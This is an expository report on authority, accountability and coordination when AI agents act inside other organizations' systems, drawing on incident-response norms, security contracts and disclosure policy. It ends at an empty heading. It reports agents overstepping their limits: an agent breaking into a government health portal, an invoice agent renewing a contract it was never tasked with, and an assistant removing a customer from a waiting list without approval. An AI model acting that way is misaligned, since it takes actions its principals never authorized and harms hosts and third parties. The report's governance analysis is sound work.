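# Authority and coordination when one organization's AI agent acts inside another's systems

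## What it means for an agent to act in another organization's systems

An AI agent is software that chooses and carries out its own steps toward a goal, usually with a large language model making the choices. Many agents stay inside the systems of the organization that runs them, but others act in systems that belong to someone else. For example, a security company's agent disconnects a client's server from the network, or a shopping agent logs in to a store for a customer. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and reached files that were not public, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). In such cases, people have to work out who allowed the action, who is accountable for the result, and how to keep the software of several organizations from interfering with one another.

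### Agents and the parties around them

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a cycle. The model plans a step towards the goal. A program around it, the harness, turns the plan into an action, such as a command or a web request, and feeds the outcome back to the model, which plans the next step. A chatbot that only answers questions has no such cycle and is not an agent in this sense. Rule-based automation can run through a similar cycle without a language model, but an administrator deciding whether to let it in can read a rule such as "isolate any machine that contacts this address" before it takes effect. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent with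 a language model makes its decisions while it runs, often from ambiguous instructions. Its operator therefore cannot fully predict what it will do.

The operator is the organization that runs an agent and sets its task. The host organization is the one whose systems the agent acts in. The principal is the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. One party may fill two of these roles. When a hospital hires a security company to run an agent in the hospital's systems, the company is the operator and the hospital is both host and principal. Several parties may also share a role. If the hospital rents its server from a data centre, both are hosts.

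The operator may also rely on the maker of the language model and the vendor of the platform on which the agent runs. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides the duties among them. A business that runs its own agents manages their credentials and access controls, and the model's maker supplies only the model's output. When a vendor runs the platform, the vendor secures the service, separates customers from one another, and protects any credentials it stores. The customer still decides what data the agent may access, what authority it has, and when a person must approve its actions.

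The OpenAI guide holds the person or organization that deployed an agent responsible for the outcome, which suits OpenAI because it sells models for others to deploy. Reid and colleagues instead attribute an agent's actions to its principal. The two rules can give different results for the security company's agent in the hospital, because the company deployed the agent but it acts on the hospital's authority.

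### Four separate questions

Authentication establishes who is acting. According to South, authenticating an agent takes two checks: that the software is what it claims to be, and that the human user is genuine and intended to give the agent specific permissions. Users bypass both checks when they give the agent their own password. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes this habit as common and warns that a business may then struggle to tell the agent from the customer.

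Authority is the right to take an action, as distinct from the technical ability to take it. OpenAI illustrates the difference with an agent that processes invoices. The agent finds that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The company's controls may allow both the vendor and the amount, but renewing the subscription commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task.

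An agent gets its authority by delegation, when a principal grants it part of the principal's own authority. The grant's scope is the systems, actions and period it covers, and the principal can revoke the grant early. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) formalizes a delegation as a link between a person, an agent, a permission and a time interval. For instance, Alice lets AgentX trade up to $50,000 between times t₁ and t₂. Ownership is recorded as just the pair of Alice and AgentX, with no time interval. AgentX loses its right to trade after t₂, but Alice is still responsible for what it did. Because the scheme ties an agent to a responsible human, it fits a private trader better than a hospital that shares a server with two contractors.

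Accountability is the duty to explain an action, repair its effects and bear its consequences. It continues after authorization ends and is often harder to establish. An article from O'Reilly, the technology publisher, describes an assistant that passes a financial report to an email agent, which sends the highlights to three people. The logs may record that one service called another, but not that anyone approved the delegation. The article's author is developing a protocol to fill this gap, and so has a stake in the claim that it exists. Reid and colleagues, who have no such product, describe the same problem between organizations, where each keeps its own logs and nothing links them by default.

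Coordination concerns how well one agent's actions fit with everyone else's. Correct identities and valid permissions do not guarantee it, since one authorized action can undo another. Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages; Reid and colleagues count a shared file system as enough of a link for one agent's behaviour to depend on another's. Standards bodies have given coordination less attention than the other three questions. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public many questions about identification, authentication, authorization, auditing and prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input), but none about how agents of different organizations should avoid interfering with each other on the same system.

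### Three kinds of crossing

How much each question matters depends on how the agent came to be in the host's systems. The host may have invited it under a contract, as is usually the case with a managed security provider, a company that clients pay to monitor their systems and often to respond to attacks on them. The host can then issue and revoke the agent's credentials, and it knows whom to call. Disputes tend to be about whether the contract covered a particular action on a particular machine at a particular time.

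A user of the host's service may also invite an agent that the host does not want. Amazon went to court to stop an assistant from Perplexity, an AI company, that shops on Amazon.com for its users. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, lifted an order that had barred the assistant from the site. The panel reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers under the CFAA, the main US statute against computer intrusion, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). A user's invitation is still not the host's consent. In a footnote, which McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) reproduces, the court left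 Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users.

Finally, an agent may enter without an invitation from the host or any of its users, as in the Medicare portal. The host may not know who operates the agent and may have no credential to revoke. It has to block the agent, repair the damage and find out afterwards whose agent it was.

A single task can pass from one kind of crossing to another. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that starts in an environment with agreed rules, then follows a link supplied by another party's agent to the open internet, where those rules do not apply. They sort deployments by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share: one organization governs every agent, several organizations accept a shared framework, or no central authority exists. This sorting reveals gaps in governance that looking at contracts alone would miss.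 For example, a hospital may have separate agreements with its security provider and its software vendor, while those two have none with each other, even though their agents meet on the same server.

Official US guidance has started with the easier cases. Booth and colleagues proposed to begin with agents inside enterprises, including those that take security actions, and to leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. A contractor's agent is external but trusted, so it fits neither category well. The page for the project, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the agency now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence"), still lists its status as soliciting comments.

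### One server, three agents

An invented example puts the four questions to work. A hospital keeps its medication orders on one server, and three agents can change that server. A security provider operates an agent that detects and stops intrusions. The hospital operates an agent that keeps clinical systems running. The vendor of the ordering software operates an agent that installs updates. One night the following happens:

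1. At 2:10 the security provider's agent finds signs of an intruder and isolates the server, cutting every network connection except its own.
2. At 2:16 the hospital's agent finds that the wards cannot reach the ordering software. It detects no fault in the machine and reconnects it.
3. At 2:25 the vendor's agent, able to reach the server again, finds a version with a known security flaw, installs the patch and restarts the machine.

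Isolating the server is a form of containment, which means stopping an intrusion from spreading. Authentication is simple if the provider's agent has its own credential. If the provider's analysts and agents all share one account, the hospital cannot tell from its log whether a person or the software made a decision. The agent was able to isolate the server but may not have been authorized to, because the hospital may have agreed in advance to isolation only for office laptops and required a telephone call for anything clinical. If a patient gets a dose late because of the outage, the family will turn first to the hospital, even if the hospital later recovers compensation from the provider. The provider's agent sent no notice, so the hospital's agent handled the isolation as an ordinary fault.

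When the hospital's agent restores the server, it crosses no organizational boundary, because the hospital is operator, host and principal at once. The agent's identity is not in doubt, and the hospital has authority over its own machine. It is less clear whether the hospital had delegated enough of that authority to the agent. The agent's task was to bring services back after faults, and lifting a security measure is a different decision. If the intruder then reaches other machines, the provider will argue that it had contained the attack, and the hospital will reply that nobody told it there was one, a dispute that a short message at 2:10 might have prevented.

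The patch raises the problem of identity again. If the vendor's agent logs in with a long-lived key, the key does not prove identity, as NIST points out, because anyone who obtains it can use it. During a break-in, the hospital needs to know whether the vendor or the intruder logged in at 2:25. The support agreement may permit patches, perhaps only during set maintenance hours, and might not mention servers under investigation. The patch closes the flaw but does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The restart also wipes the machine's memory, where investigators might have found traces of the attack. The vendor would expect to be responsible for a defective patch, but it is hard to say who is responsible for evidence lost when the patch worked. At 2:31 the provider's agent finds the server back online with altered program files and isolates it again.

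All three agents may have held valid credentials and followed their instructions, yet the hospital still loses its ordering system and the intruder gets fifteen minutes of network access. OpenAI advises companies to judge an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. Applying that measure to each agent separately would have missed much of the danger here, because the harm came from the sequence of their actions. None of the three organizations could have tested that sequence alone, because each would have needed the others' agents. Reid and colleagues list this among the gaps that arise when several organizations are involved.

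Their 2026 consultations with Australian industry suggest how such a situation can arise. They found that companies rarely connect agents on purpose, but agents working for different people may interact through shared documents, calendars and code. They give no counts, and the interactions they describe took place within single organizations. The hospital's case extends the pattern to three organizations, none of which designed the agents as one system.

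### What each kind of evidence can show

Norms among incident response teams show what professionals expect of one another when they work for different organizations. These norms do not bind outsiders, and writing a norm down does not prove that teams follow it. Contracts record what a client lets its provider do and who has agreed to pay, but they cover only the parties that signed. A court ruling has legal force, but it applies to one set of facts. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged this limit in a passage that McCarthy quotes: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open whether Perplexity might still be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims.

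Technical specifications define what a credential can express and what a machine can check. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) finds that the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a common standard for messages between agents, covers endpoint authentication and broad scopes, while newer research mechanisms tie authority to particular operations. A specification cannot show whether organizations use it as intended, or whether the person who granted access had the right to do so. In experiments, researchers can stage the same collision many times and change one condition at a time, but they use simplified networks that no real patients depend on. Incident reports describe real systems and real damage, usually from one party's point of view. Organizations seldom publish cases where an agent worked in another organization's systems without trouble, so these reports are a poor guide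 to how often agents collide.

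## What incident response teams agreed about authority and contact

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine across the internet. It infected the same computers repeatedly, until they could do little besides run copies of it. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities worked out how the worm operated and wrote repairs within days, but they had no agreed way to get the repairs to everyone who needed them. Many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves, so they couldn't receive the repairs by email.

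Experts met soon afterwards to work out how to do better. According to the *Handbook for Computer Security Incident Response Teams (CSIRTs)* (West-Brown, Stikvoort and colleagues, 2003), they called for a single point of contact that people could trust with security information. This led to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the first CSIRTs.

### Trust instead of command

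Because nobody owned the internet, no one could put CERT/CC in charge of it. The center could warn a university and ask it to act, but the university could decline. CERT/CC was based at Carnegie Mellon but was not the university's response team. By January 2003 the internet had grown from about 60,000 machines to 171.6 million, too many for one team to serve across time zones, languages and cultures. Companies, universities and governments set up their own teams, each serving a group of users and organizations called its constituency.

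Cooperation among these teams is mostly informal and voluntary. West-Brown and colleagues consider this an advantage because a team can share details quickly with contacts it trusts and be more careful with strangers. They note some formal hierarchies, such as the US military's, where one team coordinates the army, navy and air force teams. Since 1990, many teams have also belonged to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which admits new members on the recommendation of existing ones and has no power to give members orders during an incident.

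In one of the handbook's examples, a new administrator at a British university called CERT/CC at three in the morning for help with an incident. He did not know that a British team, JANET-CERT, served universities like his. A CERT/CC staff member helped him at once and told him about JANET-CERT, which could also advise him on the legal situation.

West-Brown and colleagues estimate that a new incident response team needs about a year before its constituents report to it steadily. But when a company's agent turns up on the server of an organization the company has never worked with, that organization may have only minutes to decide whether to believe what the company says.

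### Levels of authority over a machine

The handbook sorts teams by the authority they have over their constituents. Its example is a newly announced, patchable flaw that lets intruders take over a machine. The table shows what a team may do at each level of authority and what that level would mean for the security provider's agent on the hospital's medication server.

| Authority | What the team may do | The provider's agent at 2:10 |
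|---|---|---|
| Full | Require owners to disconnect until they have installed the patch, and disconnect those who refuse | Isolates the server |
| Shared | Advise owners to disconnect, take part in the decision and help carry it out | Recommends isolation and waits for a joint decision |
| None | Warn owners, pass on information and urge them to install the patch | Sends an alert and leaves the server connected |
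| Indirect | Put pressure on owners through another relationship, as a network company can with an internet provider it supplies | Leaves the server connected while the provider presses the hospital to act |

The same division applies to a machine that an intruder already controls, so only a team with full authority may isolate it against the owner's wishes. A hospital that requires a telephone call before its provider isolates a clinical server has given the provider only shared authority over that server. West-Brown and colleagues accept that contracts can change the level of authority for particular services. A client can also change it for individual measures by pre-authorizing them.

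Shared authority is the hardest level to carry over to an agent. It depends on a conversation, and at 2:10 in the morning there may be nobody at the hospital to talk to. If nobody answers, an agent that waits effectively has no authority, while one that treats silence as consent has full authority. A hospital that chooses this level therefore needs either someone on duty with the power to decide or a written rule for what happens when nobody answers.

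The levels describe what a team may do to its constituents, but not how a constituent can stop the team. The hospital can revoke the agent's credential, and the provider can switch the agent off. The company that makes the underlying model has something like indirect authority, since it can suspend the provider's account but has no right over the server. None of these steps reconnects the server, so whoever stops the agent also has to know what state the agent left behind.

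Several incident response teams may serve the same constituent. West-Brown and colleagues report cases where such teams failed to coordinate, duplicated each other's work and became antagonistic. Two teams served German federal offices, one for the research network that connected them and one for the government. The government's team handled incident response, the network's team could help with technical analysis, and they discussed any response that affected both. The hospital's three agents share a server but have no such division of work.

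### What a team publishes about itself

A caller can respect the limits of a team's authority only if the team has made them known. *Expectations for Computer Security Incident Response* (Brownlee and Guttman, 1998), better known as RFC 2350, provides a common template for doing this. Teams use it to give their contact details, opening hours, mission, constituency and sponsoring organization. They also describe their authority, the incidents they handle, the level of support they offer, what they disclose to others and how a correspondent can check that a message is genuine.

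Brownlee and Guttman ask teams to distinguish the systems they control from the constituency they serve. A national team may serve every hospital in a country without controlling any of their machines. They also warn that publishing a statement of authority can expose a team to liability claims, and they recommend getting legal advice. That risk gives a company a reason to describe its agent's powers vaguely, though a host needs a precise description.

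If the security provider published such a page for its agent, the hospital's staff would know whom to call when they found the server isolated. They would also need details that the template has no separate place for:

- the account name under which the agent appears in the logs
- the actions it can take without a person's approval
- the person who can halt it at that hour

Teams can add to the form. The security company Cipher, for example, has headings for response time and exclusions in its version.

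RFC 2350 sets no deadline for answering, so each team promises its own response time. A reply within an hour would be quick for a human team, but the whole sequence on the hospital's server took 21 minutes. Telephone contact alone is too slow for that, so the first notice would have to go from one piece of software to another. FIRST already advises teams, in its CSIRT services framework, to expect both automated and manual reports. However, most RFC 2350 pages are prose written for human readers, and an agent would have to interpret them to learn what another team is allowed to do.

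Authentication then becomes more important. If the hospital's agent obeys any message asking it to leave the server isolated, it will also obey an intruder's message asking it to reconnect. The template's authentication section is where teams can publish their encryption keys, which people use to check signed email. Software can make the same check if someone has decided beforehand which keys to accept and for which requests.

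All of this assumes that the host knows whose agent it is dealing with. When an agent arrives uninvited, the network address in the logs often identifies only a cloud company, whose abuse desk may be able to identify the customer and stop the machine. The operator can find the host's security contact more easily if the host publishes a security.txt file, a small machine-readable file that lists the contact at a fixed location on the host's website.

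### What the parties may repeat

Once the parties are in touch, they have to settle who else may see what they exchange. Many teams use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that FIRST maintains and that the sender of a message chooses:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows sharing within the recipient's organization and with its clients, where they need to know. The variant TLP:AMBER+STRICT excludes the clients.
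- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing within the recipient's wider professional community, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

Anyone who wants to share information more widely than its label allows has to ask the sender. The labels have no legal force of their own, and a recipient who ignores them mainly risks receiving nothing next time.

If the hospital labels its account of the night TLP:AMBER and sends it to the security provider, the provider may show it to staff who need it and warn other clients in the same danger. The company that made the agent's model is neither staff nor client, so the provider must ask the hospital before sharing the account with it, even if the model's behaviour is what needs explaining. The hospital could save time by agreeing in advance that the company may see the agent's instructions and commands, with patient data removed.

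An agent may also pass a message on by reading it, because the text often goes to the model maker's servers. FIRST lets the designers of automated exchanges decide how to use TLP in them, as long as they follow the standard. A maker that processes the text and must keep it confidential resembles a company that hosts email, but keeping the text to train later models is much harder to reconcile with TLP:RED or TLP:AMBER.

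Developers also exchange information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from an association of AI developers, distinguishes the ongoing exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports to a government body. If the maker used the hospital's logs to prevent a repeat, that would be part of the informal exchange. The hospital's agreement to that use would not cover using the logs in a report to a regulator.

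Under FIRST's ethics code, members of response teams should also act only within their authorization, keep confidences, inform those they serve about threats, and answer inquiries promptly, even if only to confirm receipt. An agent cannot owe such duties, so they fall on the staff who deploy it. By that standard, an operator should contact the host as soon as it learns that its agent has intruded. The Australian government did not hear about the June intrusion into its Medicare portal until September 2026.

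### Guidance for agents in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 NIST issued Revision 3 of SP 800-61, its main guidance on incident response. The previous edition, from 2012, described a cycle that ran from preparation through containment to a review of lessons learned. The new one is organized around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The change makes incident response part of an organization's daily risk management and less the job of a separate team.

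*800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that Revision 3 does not presume that defenders use AI, though it does leave room for automation. The examples NIST publishes with the framework include security tools that contain attacks automatically and managed security providers that contain them for clients. The hospital's provider could cite either example to defend the isolation at 2:10, but neither would help the hospital decide what its own agent should do six minutes later.

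It is also unclear whether the events at the hospital that night would count as a security incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories. An AI cybersecurity incident is an event that endangers an AI system or its information "without lawful authority". An AI-induced incident is one where the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. The intruder's break-in is an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whatever part AI played in it. The hospital's agent, however, had valid access when it reconnected the server, and nobody had tampered with the agent, so its action fits only the AI-induced category.

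The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft had also argued, in comments to NIST, that the definitions in SP 800-61 and in the federal information security law, FISMA, do not suit an authorized agent that causes harm. NIST plans separate work on each of the two categories. Raunak and Cihon want the work on misuse and malfunction to concentrate on harm to national security and public safety, and a few hours without a medication system might not qualify. At the workshop, NIST also held a panel on roles and responsibilities in incident response "in the era of AI Agents".

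In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026), who works for In-Q-Tel, an investor in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it. Brennen also recommends that the organization's policy name the person who makes decisions during an incident and the person accountable for the response. The hospital's containment plan would have to cover the provider's and the vendor's agents as well as the hospital's own, since halting only one of the three could leave the server in the wrong state.

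National agencies have focused on limiting what agents can do. On May 1, 2026, six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In its announcement, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) lists accountability gaps among the risks and advises against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, highlights the guidance on tracing agents' actions. An organization that cannot establish what caused an agent's action may also struggle to determine who is liable.

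Later Australian documents are more specific. On July 24, 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate advised organizations to give agents only the permissions their tasks require, have people approve high-impact actions, and keep full logs. The government's Digital Transformation Agency requires mechanisms such as kill switches, which halt an agent, and rollback, which restores the last safe state. These measures establish who can stop an agent when one organization controls both the agent and the system it changes.

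An agent's actions are harder to undo when they affect another organization's system. In August the Australian Signals Directorate discussed a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the change. In such a case, an operator can halt its own agent, but only someone with control over the booking system can restore the customer's place.

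### When agents report flaws faster than people can fix them

Response teams also have customs for flaws that nobody has yet exploited. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes the details. If the maker does not respond, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. FIRST's guidelines for multi-party disclosure cover flaws that affect several makers at once, such as a flaw in a library that many products use. The guidelines call for clear communication among the parties, a coordinator where one would help, and a quick response if the flaw becomes public early.

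Agents now find software flaws at a scale that tests these customs. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source code and reports what they find to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* largely follows the older norms on authority. The company examines closed-source software only with authorization and generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is. It also promises to try to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports.

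On November 2, 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard listed 37,966 possible flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, responded to 3,635 and, to Anthropic's knowledge, patched 629 flaws. In May, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which Coopersmith (2026) sent to a security mailing list, gave the total as 1,596 reports in 281 projects.

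VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker account. Its author, Patrick Garrity, counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, only 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Garrity called the figures damning.

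The two counts of repairs are compatible. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article in a German technology publication, explains that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. The ledger marks only 217 of those as "fixed". Even by the larger count, about seven in eight reports had no known patch, but many of the reports were recent. The ledger gained 4,613 entries in the eight weeks before the count, and maintainers then had 90 days before publication. Garrity's comparison of the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, because maintainers had never received most of those findings.

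Garrity also reads too much into the ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in the same period. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a duplicate is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. The rise is therefore little evidence for his view that other people find and fix flaws while reports wait. Duplicates do make extra work for maintainers, because Anthropic found that many of the reports it had already sent were duplicates.

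The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic's 94.2% validity rate covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. Another 3,225 reports went directly to maintainers and may include false positives. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity, though one project is a small sample. Since October 26, KIberblick notes, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

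Anthropic attributes the backlog to the time human review takes. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic had been able to review about 6,000. In response, the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that lets maintainers request scans and check the results themselves. Some maintainers had asked for everything in bulk, and Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unverified reports. The company cautions that patches are a lagging measure because they take a long time to write. When Poireault's article appeared, Anthropic had not responded to his request for comment on Garrity's figures.

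Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities. They agree that AI finds real flaws and that people cannot check them as fast as models find them. They differ on who should do the extra work. OSS Scanner passes it to maintainers, with their consent. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search, prefers to check each finding before reporting it. It says maintainers have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports, but checking first limits how many flaws anyone can report.

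Anthropic is nevertheless giving maintainers less time. It will publish flaws it reports from January 1, 2027 after 30 days if they are serious and after 45 days otherwise, down from 90 days for both. According to *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), the company is making the change because the old norms assumed that repairs moved at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Anthropic says it now sees more rediscovery but gives no figures. If it is right, a long period of secrecy protects users less than it used to, because an attacker using a model may find the flaw in the meantime. Fixes have been slow so far, which suggests that some projects will miss the new deadlines.

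The change would affect the hospital through its vendor. If the ordering software contains an open-source library with a serious flaw, the library's maintainers must write a patch, the vendor must build and test a new version, and the hospital must find a safe time to install it. Anthropic will generally publish full technical details 30 days after the library's patch appears, instead of 45. It may wait longer when a patch is unusually hard to deploy, and it promises to agree on a separate timetable for software such as critical infrastructure. But the vendor can't ask for a separate timetable unless it knows that the flaw affects its product, and Anthropic may not know that the vendor uses the library.

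The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*), so a maintainer who signs up for unreviewed reports cannot tell from the announcement how long those reports will stay private.

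## What managed security contracts permit and who pays

The hospital can negotiate a contract with the security provider whose agent isolates its server. Many such providers call their service managed detection and response (MDR). The contract specifies much of what incident response teams leave to trust, including which actions the provider may take, whom it must call, and how much it owes for a mistake.

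Several providers publish their standard terms or instructions. A large hospital can negotiate different terms and will usually keep them confidential, so the published versions are closer to an opening offer. They record what a provider promised, but not how often providers isolate the wrong machine or what they pay when they do.

### From notifying the client to acting alone

Under Sophos' *Managed Detection and Response and Managed Detection and Response Plus*, a service description that the company revised on October 9, 2026, each client chooses a response mode before the service starts:

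- Notify Only: Sophos investigates and gives advice, and the client carries out every response.
- Collaborate: Sophos needs the client's written consent before it acts, although it may query machines and collect evidence without asking.
- Collaborate then Authorize: Sophos asks first, but may act alone if it has made reasonable attempts to reach all the client's contacts and none has acknowledged.
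- Authorize: Sophos acts first and informs the client afterwards.

The actions include isolating a machine, stopping programs, deleting malicious files, disabling users and changing security settings. In its product documentation, Sophos compares the client to a captain and itself to a co-pilot under Collaborate, and itself to the captain under Authorize. The third mode is a written rule for when the client's contacts do not respond, but Sophos does not specify how many minutes it must spend trying to reach them. On the hospital's server, only six minutes passed before another agent intervened.

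Other providers let clients approve particular actions in advance. According to Secureworks' *Proactive Response Actions Overview*, the company's analysts need explicit permission to isolate a machine, block an address or disable a user, unless the client has already authorized that action. BT, which manages CrowdStrike's security software for business clients, only recommends actions on its lowest package, but on the two higher packages it automatically takes the actions the client has agreed to in advance and asks about the rest.

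Providers also differ on whether they need consent to collect evidence. Trend Micro needs the client's approval for the remote session in which its staff copy a machine's memory, whereas Sophos may collect evidence without consent even in its Collaborate mode. A memory copy authorized in advance could have preserved the traces that the hospital lost when the vendor's agent restarted its server.

The argument for pre-authorization is speed. Futurum's *CrowdStrike Deepens Agentic SOC Strategy Across Partners, Services, and Devices* puts the average "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and move to another machine, at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Companies that sell automated response benefit from reporting short times, but even a much longer average would leave little time for phone calls. Sophos asks clients to make reasonable efforts to acknowledge urgent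 messages within 60 minutes, so a hospital could meet that standard and still approve the isolation after the intruder had reached another machine.

The argument against automatic isolation is that a mistake can be disruptive. Elastic's *Isolate a host* warns that it can block critical business processes. Tyler Waldo, a security director at Salesforce, made a similar point about defensive agents that wrongly shut something down for a customer. Whether isolation is worth that risk depends on the machine, since losing a laptop for an hour inconveniences one office worker but losing a hospital's medication server affects every ward.

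### Machines that a client can exclude

Clients can deal with this difference by excluding sensitive machines. Microsoft's *Understanding managed response* describes such exclusions in Defender Experts for XDR, a service in which Microsoft's analysts respond to attacks for the client. The analysts may isolate or release a device, quarantine files, restrict which programs run, disable or enable a user, and delete emails. A client can exclude devices and users, singly or in groups, but cannot allow some types of action and forbid others. If the hospital excludes its medication server to prevent isolation, Microsoft's analysts will not quarantine a malicious file there either. They will only send guidance, which the hospital's staff must carry out.

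Microsoft also offers automatic attack disruption, which contains attacks without waiting for an analyst. A client that wants to opt out entirely must open a support case and explain why. Microsoft recommends excluding specific machines or users instead. A hospital that wants to keep a server connected should therefore check the exclusions for both the analysts and the automatic system.

Rapid7's *Eligibility Requirements* lets a client exclude at most 1,000 machines and 1,000 users from quarantine, too few for a hospital with 1,500 bedside computers. Alert Logic clients can choose to automatically isolate every machine that triggers a critical incident, and adding exclusions is optional. The company suggests excluding the security team's own computers so that the team isn't locked out during an attack.

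A client may also have trouble finding out what it has authorized. Arctic Wolf installs its containment software on Windows machines by default, so it is technically able to contain them from the start, though it may not have the authority. Its *Managed Detection and Response Supplemental Product Terms* (2025) does not cover who approves containment and refers clients to a separate product description. Arctic Wolf explains elsewhere that its actions run automatically or through analysts, depending on the client's preferences and on playbooks (written sequences of response steps). The hospital may therefore have granted authority through a settings page that its lawyers never read.

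Sophos may also expand what a client has authorized, because it can add response actions at its sole discretion and update its service description by posting a new version online. A client's earlier choice of Authorize could then cover an action that did not exist when the client agreed. Under Arctic Wolf's *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), the company notifies clients of changes, and a client that objects within 30 days keeps the old terms until its subscription ends. The hospital could ask for a similar term under which the agent may not use a new response action until the hospital approves it.

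### Who has to answer

Sophos requires every client to name a primary contact and an alternate who both have the knowledge and authority to approve a response. If a contact's number is out of date, Sophos accepts no responsibility for any resulting delay.

The hospital might not get a call. For the most severe cases, Sophos phones the client whether it needs approval or has already acted. For cases one level lower, it phones only if it has not contained the threat or needs something from the client. Otherwise it updates the case record. Sophos decides the severity, and its decision is final under the contract. If it rated the incident at the lower level, the provider's agent could isolate the medication server at 2:10 under Authorize, and the hospital's night staff would receive only an email.

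If the hospital buys the service through a local IT company, that company must explain the risks and obtain the hospital's consent to the service. The IT company is also Sophos's contact, which adds a step: Sophos calls the IT company, which then has to find someone at the hospital.

Software could receive the notice sooner. Microsoft marks an incident as assigned to its analysts when they decide to investigate, and a client's tools can check for such changes about once a minute. The hospital could instruct its agent not to reconnect any server involved in an open incident. If the provider had opened an incident before isolating the machine, that rule would have prevented the reconnection at 2:16 even with nobody awake to read the email.

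### Who restores the service

Reconnecting a machine is usually the provider's job. Microsoft lists release from isolation among its analysts' actions. Arctic Wolf's *Lift host containment* describes a notice that appears on a Windows machine when the company ends a quarantine, and tells administrators where to confirm the release. Rapid7's *On demand response actions* instructs clients to set up automations for both quarantine and release. But when Rapid7 uses certain other companies' tools to contain a machine, it loses its connection to that machine, and the client must supply any evidence the analysts request.

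Reconnecting a system to the network is only one step in returning to normal work. Sophos excludes system restoration and recovery from its incident response, even for clients on its higher tier, and WatchGuard expects clients to follow its recommendations to resume operations. Neither company could handle the whole recovery alone. While the medication server is offline, nurses write orders on paper, and afterwards someone has to enter those orders, check which doses patients received, and look for duplicates. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), an analysis of accountability for AI agents, also distinguishes getting systems running from knowing which transactions are valid. It describes recovery as perhaps the least developed part of the arrangements between companies and their vendors.

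Sophos sets a 30-minute target for its first step in a case, but no target for lifting a mistaken isolation. A hospital would want one, because the cost depends mostly on how long the outage lasts.

### A permissions table for the hospital

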